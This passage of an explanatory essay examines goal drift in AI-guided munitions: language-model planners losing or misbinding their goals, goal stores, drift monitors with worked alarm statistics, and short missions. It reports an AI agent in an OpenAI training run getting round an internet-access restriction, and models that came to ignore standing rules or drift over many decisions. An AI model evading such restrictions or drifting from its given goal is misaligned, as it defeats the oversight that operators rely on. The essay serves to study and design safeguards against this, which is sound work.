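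Larger changes need a new review, as Directive 3000.09 requires for substantial ones. If an update goes wrong, engineers can restore an earlier version. They should keep the original approved version, because recent versions may already contain part of the shift. In the example, restoring the version from three decoys earlier would leave the stored height at 6.38 m, and the weapon would still miss real radars. Restoring an old version also brings back any faults that later updates had corrected.

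An army can reduce the cost of a bad update by installing it on a few munitions first, since identical munitions share every fault.

### Whether reminders, monitors and short missions help

Whether repeating the goal helps a planner that has lost it during a mission depends on how the planner lost it. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures. In commitment drift, the intention is missing from the text the model later works from. In binding drift, the goal and the objects it concerns are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. Repetition restores a missing goal, but a munition that confuses the radar its operator approved with another vehicle could repeat "attack the approved radar" correctly and still attack the other vehicle.

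The experiments provide some evidence that clearer wording helps, but little that repetition alone does. In the programming tests, the rule was in the model's standing instructions throughout, and GPT-5 mini still came to ignore it. Reminders also don't help a system like the CoinRun agent, which never received its goal in words.

A separate goal store would keep the order outside the planner's growing record, so that neither old messages nor the planner could alter it. For the munition, it might hold the approved radar's track number, last position and time of approval. A small program could compare each proposed attack with these details and reject any attack on a different vehicle. This addresses binding drift better than a reminder does, provided the tracking software keeps the track number on the right vehicle. Separation helps much less if the store holds only a sentence such as "protect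 the aircraft", because the planner still has to interpret it.

The store also makes it easier to change orders. A commander can cancel the mission by changing the stored entry, and the small program will then block further attacks even if the planner continues with its old goal. This still requires a working link to the munition.

Another possibility is to monitor the planner for deviation. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that checks at the end of a task may find a deviation only after much of the work is done, which on a munition could be after the strike. It proposes training a second agent to detect and correct drift as it happens. This is difficult because each step may look reasonable by itself, and comparing each step only with the previous one could miss a long series of small changes. A monitor should therefore compare the planner's behaviour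 with the original order. The second agent may also have learned a wrong goal of its own.

A single munition provides little behaviour to monitor. Suppose lorries normally make up 5% of its proposed targets, and a changed goal raises this to 25%. An alarm that sounds at three or more lorries in ten proposals gives a false alarm about 1% of the time but detects the change only 47% of the time. With 40 proposals from several munitions that share the same fault, an alarm at six or more lorries detects the change about 96% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms. But a commander can collect 40 proposals only if the munitions report back, and some may already have attacked by then.

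The response also has to be fast enough. During an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026, an agent got round a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. The radar-hunting munition would have finished its 30-minute mission before then, so its monitor would have to block an attack automatically, and people could investigate afterwards.

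Short missions leave less time for drift to build up. In the trading tests, longer temporary phases generally led to more drift. But the relevant measure is the number of decisions, not flight time. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 decisions. A planner that decides every two minutes makes 15 decisions in half an hour, while one that decides every 10 seconds makes 180.

Starting each mission with an empty record also helps, but only if the munition does not carry over the previous one's behavior. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that passing on a complete log could spread a mistake from one munition to the next. Passing on checked facts, such as where a radar was last seen, without the previous planner's reasoning would be safer. Keeping missions very short does not correct a goal that was wrong from the start.

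### Seekers, controllers and planners

How far the findings apply to a weapon depends on what kind of software it has.

| Software | Wrong goal from training | Goal change during a mission |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow seeker that recognises targets | It can rely on a misleading feature, but has little that resembles a goal | No, if its software is frozen and it keeps no record |
| Learned controller that steers and chooses actions | Yes, as in CoinRun | Only if it has a memory or keeps learning |
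| Language-model planner | Yes, through training or a poorly worded order | Yes, as in the trading tests |

Most weapons now in service are probably too simple for goal drift. The Harpy and the Phalanx gun, for example, have no changing record of their mission that could lead them towards another goal. Browne and Bailey expect near-term military AI to consist of systems that perform specific tasks under human supervision. Such weapons are more likely to attack the wrong target because of a poorly defined target profile, a mistaken match or an enemy decoy than because their goal has changed. Money for preventing goal drift in them would be better spent on improving profiles and tests.

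This argument does not cover everything people call drift. A seeker whose training images always showed radars in sand-coloured paint may learn to look for the paint, and a frozen copy will repeat that mistake on every flight. Langosco and colleagues note that, in recognition software, a wrong goal is hard to distinguish from a lack of skill. A commander would respond to either in much the same way, by testing the seeker on radars of other colours and on sand-coloured lorries. Retraining can also shift a simple profile, as the mast example shows, even though the seeker has no plan.

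Learned controllers are closer to the CoinRun agent, because they learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded. The dogfighting software that flew the X-62A was broadly this kind of controller, but it did not have to choose whom to attack. If developers let such a controller choose its targets, the maze experiments would be a good reason to test it with the intended target far from its usual surroundings.

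The studies of language models apply most directly to planners built on such models, which armies have so far tested mainly for drafting plans. An army that wants the flexibility of these planners without the risk of goal drift in flight can keep the planner on the ground. The planner would draft the mission, a person would check the draft, and the munition would carry out the plan unchanged. But the munition would then be no better than one with fixed rules at recognising that a ceasefire had made its attack pointless.
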